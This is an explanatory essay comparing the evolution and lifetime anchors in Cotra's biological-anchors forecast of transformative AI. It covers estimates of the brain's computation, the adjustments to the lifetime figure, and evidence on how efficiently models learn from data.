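# Forecasting transformative AI from biology: the evolution anchor and the lifetime anchor compared

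## The forecasting question and the two biological estimates

Biological anchors are estimates of how much computation it would take to train a very capable AI system, based on biological quantities such as the speed at which a human brain processes information, the time a child takes to grow up, and the number of animals with nervous systems alive at once. Forecasters use them to estimate when such a system could be trained. The price of computation keeps falling, so a forecaster who knows roughly how much the training needs can estimate when a developer will be able to pay for it. The main detailed attempt is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report she wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on risks from AI, among other things.

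Two of her estimates mark the ends of the range. The lifetime anchor is the computation that one human brain performs between birth and about age 32, roughly 1e24 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). The evolution anchor is the computation of all animal nervous systems from the first neurons to modern humans, roughly 1e41 operations, which is 17 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) higher. Both are defensible estimates of how much computation it took to make a human mind. Taken at face value, the lifetime figure implies that many companies could have paid for the training in 2020, and the evolution figure implies that training would cost far more than the whole world could pay.

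### What Cotra set out to forecast

Transformative AI (TAI), as Cotra uses the term, is AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. In Daniel Filan's interview with her, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she quantified this as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth. The world economy now doubles about every 25 years, and with TAI it would double every two and a half years.

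The definition covers only effects because Open Philanthropy wanted to avoid arguments over whether the system would be one program or many, or whether a machine can love. Filan suggested that a definition that leaves the program so open might not be concrete enough, and Cotra agreed that this was a drawback. It matters for forecasting because estimating a training cost requires specifying what is being trained.

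Cotra narrowed the target to a "transformative model", a single trained model that would bring about the transformation if people ran many copies of it. She pictures a virtual human who can do whatever a remote worker can do, about as well, as fast and as cheaply. She thinks such a model would be sufficient for transformative AI but not quite necessary, since a model with some gaps and some superhuman skills might also be enough. The forecasting question is then which year an AI project will first be able to afford the computation to train a transformative model.

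That year is a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI, which could come earlier or later. It could come earlier because several specialised models might together transform the economy before anyone can afford to train the single general one. It could come later if developers have the money but lack the data and training environments. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, Holden Karnofsky adds that a developer must also find a way to give the model a huge number of tries at the important tasks, which may be prohibitively difficult for tasks like scientific research.

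Time is a further complication. Filan pointed out that a computer doing 1e20 operations per second would need about 1e5 days, or nearly three centuries, to get through 1e30 operations. Cotra replied that developers can process much of the data in parallel, so 100 million examples might take only 1,000 successive steps of 100,000 examples each. She thought this would probably solve the problem for the lower compute estimates, but she was "pretty uncertain" about the evolution anchor.

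Epoch AI, a research institute that published a guide to Cotra's report in 2022, gives two reasons for forecasting computation, even though data and ideas matter too. The practical reason is that computation comes in standard units and the other two do not. The historical reason is that many of the methods behind modern AI are decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computation to run them at scale. This makes computation a plausible bottleneck, though it doesn't show that it will remain the only one.

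### Units and a yardstick

FLOP (floating-point operations) is the total number of arithmetic operations in a computation, and FLOP/s is the number a machine does per second. The distinction is essential to this subject but easy to miss. FLOP is like distance and FLOP/s is like speed, so a computer that runs at 1e15 FLOP/s for 1,000 seconds does 1e18 FLOP.

Training a model means having it attempt a task repeatedly, such as guessing the next word of a text, and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, after each batch of attempts so that its next guesses are slightly better. Training compute is the total FLOP this takes, excluding the FLOP later used to run the finished model.

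GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, is a convenient point of comparison. It has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A multiplication and an addition go into the prediction, and about four more operations go into calculating the correction. The total is 6 × 1.75e11 × 3e11, or about 3e23 FLOP. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), rounds this to 1e23, but the difference hardly matters on a scale that runs to 1e41. Cotra uses AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, for comparison. She estimates that training it took about 1e23 FLOP and cost about $1 million.

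### One brain or all of them

The human brain shows that a physical object can have general intelligence and that a finite process can produce such an object. If that process amounts to a certain quantity of computation, then that quantity was enough to produce general intelligence at least once.

Forecasters had used the brain this way before, but mostly to estimate a rate. Cotra traces the tradition to the 1990s and names Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil. Writers in this tradition estimated how many operations per second the brain performs, extrapolated the falling price of hardware, and expected human-level AI at about the time a computer as fast as the brain would cost $1,000 or $10,000. Their predictions tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Cotra objects that even with a computer fast enough to run the brain's program, somebody still has to find the program. In machine learning, developers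 search for it through training, which can take enormously more computation than running the result for a second or a year.

The forecaster needs a total in FLOP for "training" the brain, and biology does not supply an obvious one. Epoch AI separates uncertainty about how long the training lasted from uncertainty about how much computation went on at each point during it. One could count from birth, but a newborn already has a method of learning, and perhaps a head start on faces, language and the behaviour of solid objects, which natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce. If engineers can write down a learning method as good as a baby's, the total needs to cover only one childhood. If they must search for such a method, and can search no more efficiently than natural selection did, the total must cover that search as well.

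The lifetime anchor counts only the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. Cotra multiplies 1e15 FLOP/s, her rate for the brain, by 1e9 seconds, or about 32 years, to get 1e24 FLOP. The evolution anchor instead counts the computation performed during the evolutionary search that produced human intelligence. For this she multiplies 1e25 FLOP/s, her rate for all the relevant animals alive at a typical moment, by 1e16 seconds to get 1e41 FLOP.

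One human lifetime takes about as much computation as three GPT-3 training runs, and evolution about as much as 300 million billion. At AlphaStar's price of $1 million per 1e23 FLOP, the lifetime total would cost $10 million and the evolution total $1e24, or roughly ten billion years of world economic output at its 2020 level. Epoch AI illustrates the contrast with a picture of the evolutionary tree. The evolution anchor covers every branch with neurons, while the lifetime anchor covers 32 years in the life of one of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, which is too small to draw.

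Cotra placed four other anchors between these extremes. Three are neural network anchors, which use the brain's processing rate as a guide to model size and machine-learning scaling laws to estimate how much training data is needed. The fourth is a genome anchor, which bases the number of parameters on the number of bytes in the human genome.

Filan asked Cotra why she would look to jellyfish and nematodes when she could extrapolate from AI's own track record. Cotra answered that people cannot agree on what to plot. She had heard that AI has automated 0.1% of jobs and so is a thousand years from finishing, and she had also heard that AI has solved vision, hearing, language and motor control, so that somebody only has to put the pieces together. FLOP can at least be counted. Filan wondered whether this was false precision, and whether it might be more honest to admit ignorance when the graph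 is unclear. Cotra replied that her real uncertainty ran from about 10 years to about 80, not from one year to a thousand, and that biology had helped to narrow it. Her reply assumes that the true requirement lies somewhere among the anchors, which counting FLOP cannot establish on its own.

### From a count to a year

Both anchors go through the same procedure.

1. Estimate a rate. For the lifetime anchor this is the FLOP/s of one human brain. For the evolution anchor it is the FLOP/s of an average ancestor, which Cotra assumes to be about that of a nematode worm.
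2. Multiply up to a total. The lifetime anchor needs only the number of seconds. The evolution anchor also needs the number of animals alive at any one time.
3. Adjust for the difference between engineered systems and evolved ones. Cotra raised the lifetime total by about three orders of magnitude, to 1e27, partly because the models of 2020 already needed far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. She left the evolution total at 1e41. The result is the 2020 training requirement, the FLOP needed to train transformative AI with the algorithms known in 2020.
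4. Give each anchor a weight, which is the probability that it describes the cheapest training that would work. The lifetime anchor got about 5% and the evolution anchor about 10%.
5. Project what a developer can afford. This depends on the price of computation, on willingness to spend (the most money that a developer would put into one training run in a given year) and on algorithmic progress, which lowers the requirement itself as time passes.
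6. Compare the two sides year by year. As Rohin Shah explained in a summary posted under Cotra's announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the probability for a given year is the probability that the requirement in that year is smaller than the computation available.

The last step yields a probability because Cotra treats each anchor as a distribution of values around a central figure. She told Filan that the combined estimate of how much computation a transformative model needs spans about 22 orders of magnitude, which is more than the gap between the two headline counts.

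### Where the report came from and what it concluded

Open Philanthropy began the project to find out whether a good argument supported Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. The answer would affect how the organisation spent a good deal of money. Cotra said that if transformative AI could plausibly arrive within 10 to 20 years, it made sense to put more into AI risk relative to other causes, and to make specific bets about which institutions and methods would matter. If there was no reason to expect it within 30 years, slower investments would look better, such as work with high school students, some of whose own children might become the relevant researchers.

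Cotra dated the report July 2020 and announced it on the forum LessWrong on 18 September. It ran to more than 200 pages with appendices. She said it started from discussions with two technical advisors, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, but warned readers not to take its conclusions as theirs. The conclusions were not the official view of Open Philanthropy either. She called the report a work in progress, said the numbers were "very much in flux", and asked people not to share the graphs on social media without the text. Epoch AI still described it as a draft in 2022.

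The evolution anchor's figures warrant the least confidence. Cotra wrote that she had spent the least time on this hypothesis, and that more research could easily improve the estimates behind it.

The model's median was 2052, meaning that it gave even odds that some developer would be able and willing to pay for the training by then. Cotra guessed that the reasons to expect transformative AI sooner or later than that roughly cancelled out, and rounded the median to 2050. She thought the earliest plausibly defensible median was 2040 and the latest was 2080. In Epoch AI's table of the results, the probability is about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Karnofsky's summary is similar, with more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2055. By 2022, Cotra had brought her own date forward to 2040, and in February 2026 Astral Codex Ten judged that a forecast centred on the 2050s "no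 longer seems plausible".

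## Estimating how much computation a brain does per second

Both of Cotra's totals start from a rate in FLOP/s. For the human brain, she relied on *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* by Joseph Carlsmith (2020), a colleague at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. He put the chance that this takes more than 1e21 FLOP/s at under 10%.

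The lifetime anchor uses this rate. For her neural network and genome anchors, Cotra assumes a higher rate, about 1e16, to allow for the quality of the architectures available in 2020.

Carlsmith's background is in philosophy, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. Neuroscientists have no consensus on how much computation a brain does per second. The nematode *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

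### What "enough" means

Carlsmith estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, such as solving a complex software problem within an hour or reviewing a scientific paper within a week. Only the inputs and outputs matter, so the estimate doesn't address whether the computer would be conscious.

He compares the problem to planning a bridge. If a brick bridge already crosses the river, the builder can count its bricks and learn that 100,000 are enough. The count doesn't establish the minimum, since a better design might need far fewer. Similarly, 1e15 FLOP/s is neither the brain's true speed nor the minimum for human-level performance.

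A computer with this speed also wouldn't necessarily be intelligent. In 2020 a V100, a chip widely used for AI, cost about $10,000 and ran at about 1e14 FLOP/s, so ten of them would have reached Carlsmith's figure for about $100,000. They would still have needed enough memory, fast enough connections and, above all, the right program.

### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith gives most weight to his "mechanistic method", which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's parts closely enough to reproduce what the brain can do.

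When a neuron fires, it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down its output fibre. The fibre branches and ends at synapses, the junctions with other neurons. A spike that reaches a synapse can release a chemical that raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage, and if the voltage passes a threshold, that neuron fires too. Neuroscientists often summarise how strongly a synapse affects the receiving neuron's voltage as a single number, the synaptic weight.

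This gives a simple formula:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

The brain has about 1e11 neurons, each with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses by most estimates, for a total of 1e14 to 1e15 synapses.

AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence on AI timelines, estimates that neurons fire an average of 0.1 to 2 times a second, and Cotra quotes this range. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 in his own calculation, a difference too small to matter here. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates of the brain's computing power used averages that high, but the brain doesn't use enough energy to sustain them. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie, in which an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

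The number of operations per spike is much harder to estimate. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so a modeller might represent its effect by adding the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one operation. Carlsmith allows up to 100. This covers a published estimate of 40 operations for the way channels in the receiving cell open and close over about 20 milliseconds, and leaves a margin for complications.

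- Low: 1e14 synapses × 0.1 spikes × 1 FLOP = 1e13 FLOP/s
- Middle: 3e14 synapses × 0.3 spikes × 10 FLOP = about 1e15 FLOP/s
- High: 1e15 synapses × 1 spike × 100 FLOP = 1e17 FLOP/s

With two spikes a second the high figure would be 2e17.

A model must also work out when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation may have to update every neuron 1,000 times a second, while a typical synapse receives at most one spike per second. These differences roughly cancel, so firing decisions may take about as much computation as synapses do. Carlsmith's range for firing decisions is again 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, depending on how detailed the neuron model is.

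Many earlier writers arrived at similar figures, from about 1e12 to 1e17 in various units. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them also multiplied the number of synapses by firing rates, so their estimates would share any error in that method.

### Where extra orders of magnitude could come from

The table gives the computation per second for the whole brain under different assumptions. The figures are Carlsmith's, except in the row for 10-microsecond steps, which extends his arithmetic.

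| Assumption | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| 1 FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1e13 to 1e15 |
| 100 FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1e15 to 1e17 |
| 1 FLOP per synapse every millisecond, spike or no spike | 1e17 to 1e18 |
| 1 FLOP per synapse every 10 microseconds | 1e19 to 1e20 |
| A standard biophysical model (Hodgkin–Huxley) of every neuron | 1e17 |
| A seven-layer artificial network for every neuron | 2e21 |

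**Timing.** The low figures depend on doing arithmetic at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, which adds three or four orders of magnitude if the steps are a millisecond long. Shorter steps would add more. Some neurons in an owl's auditory system respond to timing differences of less than 10 microseconds, though such cases may be too rare to affect the total much. Brains probably don't depend on the exact timing of most spikes. Carlsmith notes that in one large simulation, altering a single spike completely reorganised the network's firing within half a second. Real brains keep working even though noise shifts their spikes all the time.

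**Dendrites** are the branching fibres on which a neuron receives most of its signals. Simple models treat them as wires that carry every input to the cell body, but real dendrites can combine inputs in more complicated ways and produce spikes of their own. Carlsmith thinks they are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation firing decisions take.

The best evidence Carlsmith found that the brain performs a very large amount of computation comes from Beniaguev and colleagues (2020), who trained artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They needed a seven-layer network to do it accurately. Carlsmith estimates that this network performs about 2e10 FLOP/s, so 1e11 copies would perform 2e21 FLOP/s. When the researchers removed the effects of NMDA receptors from the simulated neuron, a network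 with a single hidden layer was enough.

He doesn't put much weight on the result because it came from a single study, unpublished at the time. The network had to predict the voltage and spikes of a simulation very precisely, and the researchers themselves thought a smaller network might be enough. Predicting a system can also take a different amount of computation from matching what it can do. For example, predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, even though a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work.

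Dario Amodei, who advised both Carlsmith and Cotra, gave a general reason to expect dendrites to add little computation. A neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 FLOP to add them up and perhaps 10 more to turn the sum into an output, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are divided among ten dendritic branches, each of which adds up 100 of them and applies its own 10-FLOP step before passing the result on, the total rises only to 1,120. Because dendrites form a tree, there can't be more of these steps than there are inputs, so under these assumptions the total can grow at most about elevenfold.

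Carlsmith points out a flaw in the argument, which assumes that the estimate already includes computation for every input at every time step. If a model processes synapses only when spikes arrive but has to update the dendrites every millisecond, a few hundred branches per neuron could still multiply the total computation by a hundred or more.

Synapses change with experience, and a model that can learn has to compute the changes. A simple rule that strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity on either side of it takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. If the brain learns by something like the method used to train artificial networks, learning roughly doubles the computation required. Slower changes add little. In adult mice, for example, only 3% to 5% of the small protrusions that carry many synapses appear or disappear over two weeks. Carlsmith's best guess is that learning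 fits within 100 FLOP per spike, but he counts it among the largest uncertainties because nobody knows which rule the brain follows. Konrad Kording, one of the neuroscientists he consulted, suggested that the brain may also tune its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles into a cell. Modelling this could take far more computation because ion channels far outnumber synapses.

**Glia.** The brain's non-neuronal cells, called glia, probably process some information too. Better counts put them at about one per neuron, down from the ten that textbooks used to give. If modeling a glial cell takes no more computation than modeling a neuron, including glia would at most double the total. By one estimate, a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which suggests that it does less computation.

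Other considerations suggest a lower figure. Someone who applied the mechanistic method to a V100 without knowing how it works might budget one FLOP for each of its 2e10 transistors at each of its 1e9 clock ticks per second. That would give 2e19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times what the chip can do. Counting synapses may overestimate the brain's computation in the same way. Recordings from local networks of thousands of neurons suggest that about ten variables can describe most of their joint activity, so a model might be able to treat large groups of neurons as units. Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower figure more persuasive than those for a higher one, though he admits that it is generally easier to show that some amount of computation is enough than that it is necessary.

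### Checks from vision, energy and communication

The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, and scales up the computation the machine needs to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which has about 1e6 output fibres. He assumed that each fibre needs ten detections of edges or motion per second, and that a robot's vision program needs about 100 calculations per detection, which gives 1e9 calculations per second for the retina. The brain is a thousand to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, synapses, weight or energy use, so the estimate for the whole brain is 1e12 to 1e15 calculations per second.

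Newer neural networks that predict the spikes of retinal cells need much more computation than Moravec estimated for the retina. Carlsmith scales two of them up to the brain and gets 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s. He regards this as weak evidence for a higher requirement, because the researchers were not trying to make their networks small and because he is unsure how the computation would grow from a few cells to a whole retina. Moravec's estimate was also for a simpler task, finding edges. That takes less computation than reproducing every spike, but the retina does more than find edges.

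Another estimate compares the visual cortex with an image classifier. EfficientNet-B2 names objects about as accurately as a person on a standard test with 1,000 categories, and it needs about 1e9 FLOP per image, or 1e10 FLOP/s at ten images a second. Scaling this up to the whole brain requires knowing how much of the brain does the same job. The estimate is 1e13 FLOP/s if a thousandth of the brain does, and 1e16 if only a millionth does. Nobody knows the right fraction, partly because the visual cortex does much besides naming objects. In one study of 307 neurons in a monkey's primary visual cortex, the image on view explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half of them. Carlsmith takes the comparison as weak evidence that his main range isn't much too low.

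The limit method derives an upper bound from physics. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and the brain runs on about 20 watts. Carlsmith cites Anders Sandberg, who divided the power by the minimum energy and got an upper limit of about 2e22 irreversible operations per second. Sandberg used 1.3e-21 joules per operation, but the standard formula gives about 3e-21 at body temperature, which would lower the limit to about 7e21. The brain may operate far below either limit. Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed such limits but doesn't consider the method conclusive. The limit applies to what the brain can do with its energy, so a further argument is needed to show that a digital computer could do the same tasks with no more operations.

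The communication method compares the amount of signalling in brains and computers. AI Impacts estimated that signals in the brain cross 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 connections each second. It then assumed that the brain has the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as a small sample of existing computers, and got roughly 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not vet this estimate and mentions the method mainly to encourage further work. The method's weak point is the assumed ratio, since there is no particular reason for a brain to share it with a supercomputer.

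### Whether FLOP is the right unit

Brains don't do floating-point arithmetic. They have no central clock, their signals are partly analogue, and their components are noisy. These are reasons to doubt that a figure in FLOP/s for a brain is meaningful.

Carlsmith replies that he is estimating how much arithmetic would be enough for a computer to perform the same tasks as the brain, which doesn't require the brain to do anything resembling a FLOP. Similarly, a builder could work out how many bricks would be enough for a bridge to carry the same traffic as a steel one, even though it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is equal to.

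This answers the objection to using FLOP/s as the unit, but the estimate could still be too low. Some physical processes easily do things that take a lot of arithmetic to imitate. In an analogue circuit, two currents add when they meet in a wire, whereas a digital chip needs many transistors to compute the same sum. If the brain relies heavily on processes like this, a digital computer might need far more than 1e15 FLOP/s to match it.

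FLOP/s also doesn't measure memory or data movement. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the synaptic weights, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith assumes memory and bandwidth are plentiful. Where they aren't, a cost estimate based on FLOP alone will be too low.

### How an error carries over to the anchors

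Suppose that modeling a spike at a synapse takes ten times as much computation as Cotra assumed, in every animal. The human rate rises from 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s, and the lifetime anchor, which multiplies that rate by about 32 years, rises from 1e24 to 1e25 FLOP. The evolution anchor rises from 1e41 to 1e42 FLOP, so the gap between the two is still 17 orders of magnitude. A better general estimate of the computation per synaptic event would therefore shift both anchors by the same factor without bringing them closer together.

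If human brains alone need ten times the computation Cotra assumes, the lifetime anchor rises to 1e25 FLOP and the evolution anchor barely moves. Even if all of the roughly 1e11 people who have ever lived had reached 32, their brains would account for only 1e35 FLOP at her rate, a millionth of the evolution total. Nearly all of that total comes from other animals, which she assumes compute at about the rate of a nematode.

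The dendrite result could be an error of this second kind, because Beniaguev and colleagues imitated a neuron from the mammalian cortex, which worms lack. If each human neuron really does the equivalent of 2e10 FLOP/s and the estimate for worm neurons stays low, the lifetime anchor rises to 2e30 FLOP. The evolution anchor would rise too, since human brains alone would add up to 2e41 FLOP, but only by a small factor unless other mammals added much more. The gap would then shrink from 17 orders of magnitude to about 11.

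## Calculating the lifetime anchor and testing its assumptions

The lifetime count multiplies the brain's rate by the time that Cotra thinks an intelligent person takes to get from birth to peak productivity.

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

The choice of 32 years hardly matters. Stopping at 18 would give about 6e23 FLOP, and starting at conception would add about 2%. The brain's assumed rate of computation matters much more, since Carlsmith's range for spikes at synapses, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, would put the total between 1e22 and 1e26 FLOP.

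Cotra adjusts the 1e24 figure twice, for unrelated reasons, before using it as her estimate of the compute needed for training. Summaries of her report tend to merge the steps. Epoch AI, for example, gives 1e27 as the result of plugging in the brain's rate, but that figure already includes the first adjustment. The costs below use AlphaStar's price of $1 million per 1e23 FLOP.

| Stage | Central figure | Cost |
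|---|---|---|
| One brain from birth to age 32 | 1e24 FLOP | $10 million |
| After the penalty for engineered systems | 1e27 FLOP | $10 billion |
| After the update against low levels of compute | 1e28 FLOP | $100 billion |

### From 1e24 to 1e27

Part of the case for a penalty is that the AI systems of 2020 needed far more experience than people do. Cotra converts their training data into subjective time, roughly how long a person would take to get through the same material. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens come to about 3,000 years of reading, or 100 lifetimes of 32 years. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, trained on 7,000 years of play, or about 200 lifetimes. Her figure for AlphaStar is 400,000 years, or more than 10,000 lifetimes, yet none of these three systems was transformative.

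In her neural network anchors, a model that does ten times as much computation per second has about ten times as many parameters, and so needs more data to train. A tenfold increase in computation per second therefore multiplies the total training computation by about 100. She had already assumed that a transformative model would need to do ten times as much computation per second as the brain, which would account for two of the three orders of magnitude.

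Paul Christiano briefly compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the technologies tended to be 10 to 1,000 times worse on energy consumption, but 1,000 to 100,000 times worse on manufacturing cost. Cotra thinks the brain's FLOP/s is more like a running cost and the FLOP of a lifetime more like a manufacturing cost, so she expects a larger penalty for the lifetime total. Her remaining reason is that babies may have a head start from birth, and giving a model the same advantage could take some trial and error or some extra early learning.

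These reasons overlap. If GPT-3 needs more text than a child partly because the child starts with useful structure, the experience figures already account for some of that head start. Cotra settled on a factor of 1,000 "somewhat arbitrarily" rather than adding the reasons up.

To turn this into a distribution, she multiplied her range for the brain's rate by 1e9 seconds, and then by a penalty with a median of 1,000, a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a longer tail on the high side. If the lifetime anchor is the right one, this gives even odds that about 1e27 FLOP would be enough. The distribution is very wide, with much of it below the raw count of 1e24 and much of it above 1e30.

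In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relayed an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. He said Cotra had judged engineered systems to be about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, plus or minus one, based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. He objected that most of these comparisons have little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have produced a very similar penalty 20 years earlier or later.

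This is a problem because the rest of the model treats the requirement as a 2020 figure that falls as algorithms improve. Suppose a forecaster had used such comparisons in 2000 and arrived at 1e27 FLOP. If the requirement halves every two and a half years, which is within the range Cotra assumed, it would have fallen to about 4e24 by 2020. A forecaster who made the same comparisons in 2020 would get 1e27 for that year. The two answers differ by a factor of about 250 only because the forecasters did the calculation in different years.

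The objection doesn't justify dropping the whole penalty, because the figures for GPT-3, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five describe machine learning around 2020, and nobody could have used them in 2000.

### From 1e27 to 1e28

Cotra made the second adjustment because nobody had built transformative AI by 2020. A distribution this wide puts substantial probability on amounts of computation that companies had already bought or could easily have bought. Many companies could have spent between $30 million and $1 billion, which at AlphaStar's price buys 3e24 to 1e26 FLOP. Cotra reasoned that if that much computation were enough, some company would probably have trained a transformative model already, or at least models with a massive economic impact, and investors would have valued AI companies much more highly.

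She therefore set the probability below AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP to zero and left the probability above 1e27 unchanged. In between, she used a sliding scale, keeping a quarter of the original probability at 1e24, half at 1e25 and three quarters at 1e26. She then rescaled the result to add up to one.

The cut removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution, all of it from below the old median of 1e27. That left about 20 percentage points of probability below 1e27 and 50 above it, so the median rose, and Cotra puts the new one at about 1e28. The same cut removed about 10% of the neural network anchor that needs the least compute and under 5% of each of the others. She also counted the loss as evidence against the lifetime anchor as a whole, which is one reason she gave it a weight of only 5%.

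Above 1e23 FLOP, the evidence for this update is indirect. No company had tried 1e26 FLOP and failed, so the argument depends on what companies would have done if they had expected a profit. A company that doubted whether larger models would be profitable had no reason to spend $1 billion, even if the spending would have worked. Cotra's sliding scale partly allows for this, but its slope is a judgement. Actual training runs are better evidence. By 2022, Google had trained its language model PaLM with about 2.5e24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, without transforming the economy.

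A critic can reject either adjustment and keep the other. Without the engineering penalty, the distribution would centre on 1e24, and the same cut would remove roughly half of it instead of 30%.

### Learning per FLOP

The lifetime anchor assumes that engineers can design a system that learns about as much per FLOP as a growing brain, or at least comes within a factor of 1,000. The experience figures are not a direct test of this assumption. GPT-3 trained on 100 lifetimes of text but used only 3e23 FLOP, under a third of the lifetime count. The total is lower because, at a human reading speed of about three tokens a second, GPT-3's training used roughly 3e12 FLOP per subjective second, some 300 times less than the brain's rate.

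GPT-3 also learned much less than a person does. Cotra judged it far less useful than a human in virtually all jobs that depend on language. What matters for the anchor is how fast the total grows as developers make the model large enough to do those jobs, and she estimates this with a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

F is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second, and P is its number of parameters. H is the effective horizon length, which is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Someone predicting the next word of a text finds out at once, while someone running a company may wait years. The rest of the formula, 1,700 × P^0.8, is the number of such stretches of experience that the model needs. (The constants come from one of her worked examples.)

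For a model of about the size Cotra expected, with F at 1e16 and P at 3e14, the formula gives about 6e30 FLOP even if feedback arrives every second. That is several thousand times the adjusted lifetime figure of 1e27. Under the formula, a total near 1e24 requires a far smaller model. If F and P are both 1e11, the result is 1e23 FLOP with one-second feedback and 1e24 with ten-second feedback. Cotra thought a model that small was quite unlikely to be enough, since human designers would have to have produced an architecture much more efficient than the brain's. The total could also be that low if a brain-sized model needed vastly less data than the trend implies, but she knew of no plausible way to achieve that quickly.

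Some newer systems do need much less experience. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, collects the evidence and recalculates how much experience AlphaStar had. It uses the number of training set-ups, their speed and the 44 days they ran to derive about 13,300 years of self-play, on top of 18 years of recorded human games. This is a thirtieth of Cotra's figure, but still more than 400 lifetimes.

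EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan, trains on about two hours of play in each of 26 Atari games. On a scale where 1 is the human baseline, its mean score is 2.43 and its median is 1.29, but it beats the human score in only 15 of the games. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare, it scores 100 and the human scores about 70,000. Dreamer 4, a 2025 program, learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play alone. Large language models can often learn an unfamiliar notation from a single example.

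The two game-playing programs use extra computation to learn from less experience. EfficientZero V2 searches through imagined moves before it acts and trains again on old games, and Dreamer 4 practises inside a simulation it has learned. Size may also explain some of the human advantage, because larger models learn more from each example. The brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, whereas the computer in a recent Tesla can hold at most about 32 billion parameters. But larger models also need more computation. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* concludes that most ways of closing the gap would need more total compute than today's leading systems use. If that is right, building models that learn as much from each example as people do won't bring training computation down to the lifetime figure.

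Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that much better algorithms are still undiscovered, and guesses that one consumer gaming chip could train a human-level AI from scratch. In a comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, he objects to leaving imagined practice out of the comparison. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and similar games, trained on 40 million games against itself. Byrnes would count all of them even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the rest internally. He adds that a person replaying a memory is mostly not taking in anything new. Counting FLOP avoids this dispute because the figure of 1e24 covers everything the brain does in 32 years, including daydreaming, and a model's training total covers its imagined games.

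His other objection, which is more damaging to the anchor in its present form, is that no known general-purpose method could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring simulations, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. If one existed, he argues, somebody would have used it, because it would be far easier than what the self-driving companies do now. The essay's author gives about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied driving. That version would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's onboard computer, and nobody has tried it. Nobody has yet shown that a designed learner can match a person per FLOP across a broad range of skills.

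### What a newborn brain already contains

Critics object to starting the count at birth because they think evolution did the pre-training and childhood is only the final stage. Cotra takes a version of this objection seriously. She thinks natural selection improved the ability to learn over hundreds of millions of generations by shaping the brain's architecture, motivations, development and rules for changing synapses. Mice, crows, octopuses and dogs can all learn skills their ancestors never needed.

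*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who had people play a platform game with the familiar cues disguised. For instance, recognisable objects became plain blocks, and background textures hid which surfaces a player could stand on. When the main object cues were masked together, the time to finish rose from under two minutes to over 20, and players explored almost at random. Removing most of these cues made little difference to a learning program on a smaller, related game, since it had never relied on them. The experiment shows how much a new player's speed depends on prior knowledge. But people learn after birth, rather than inherit from evolution, that keys open doors and that ladders are for climbing, so the lifetime count already includes the computation for that knowledge.

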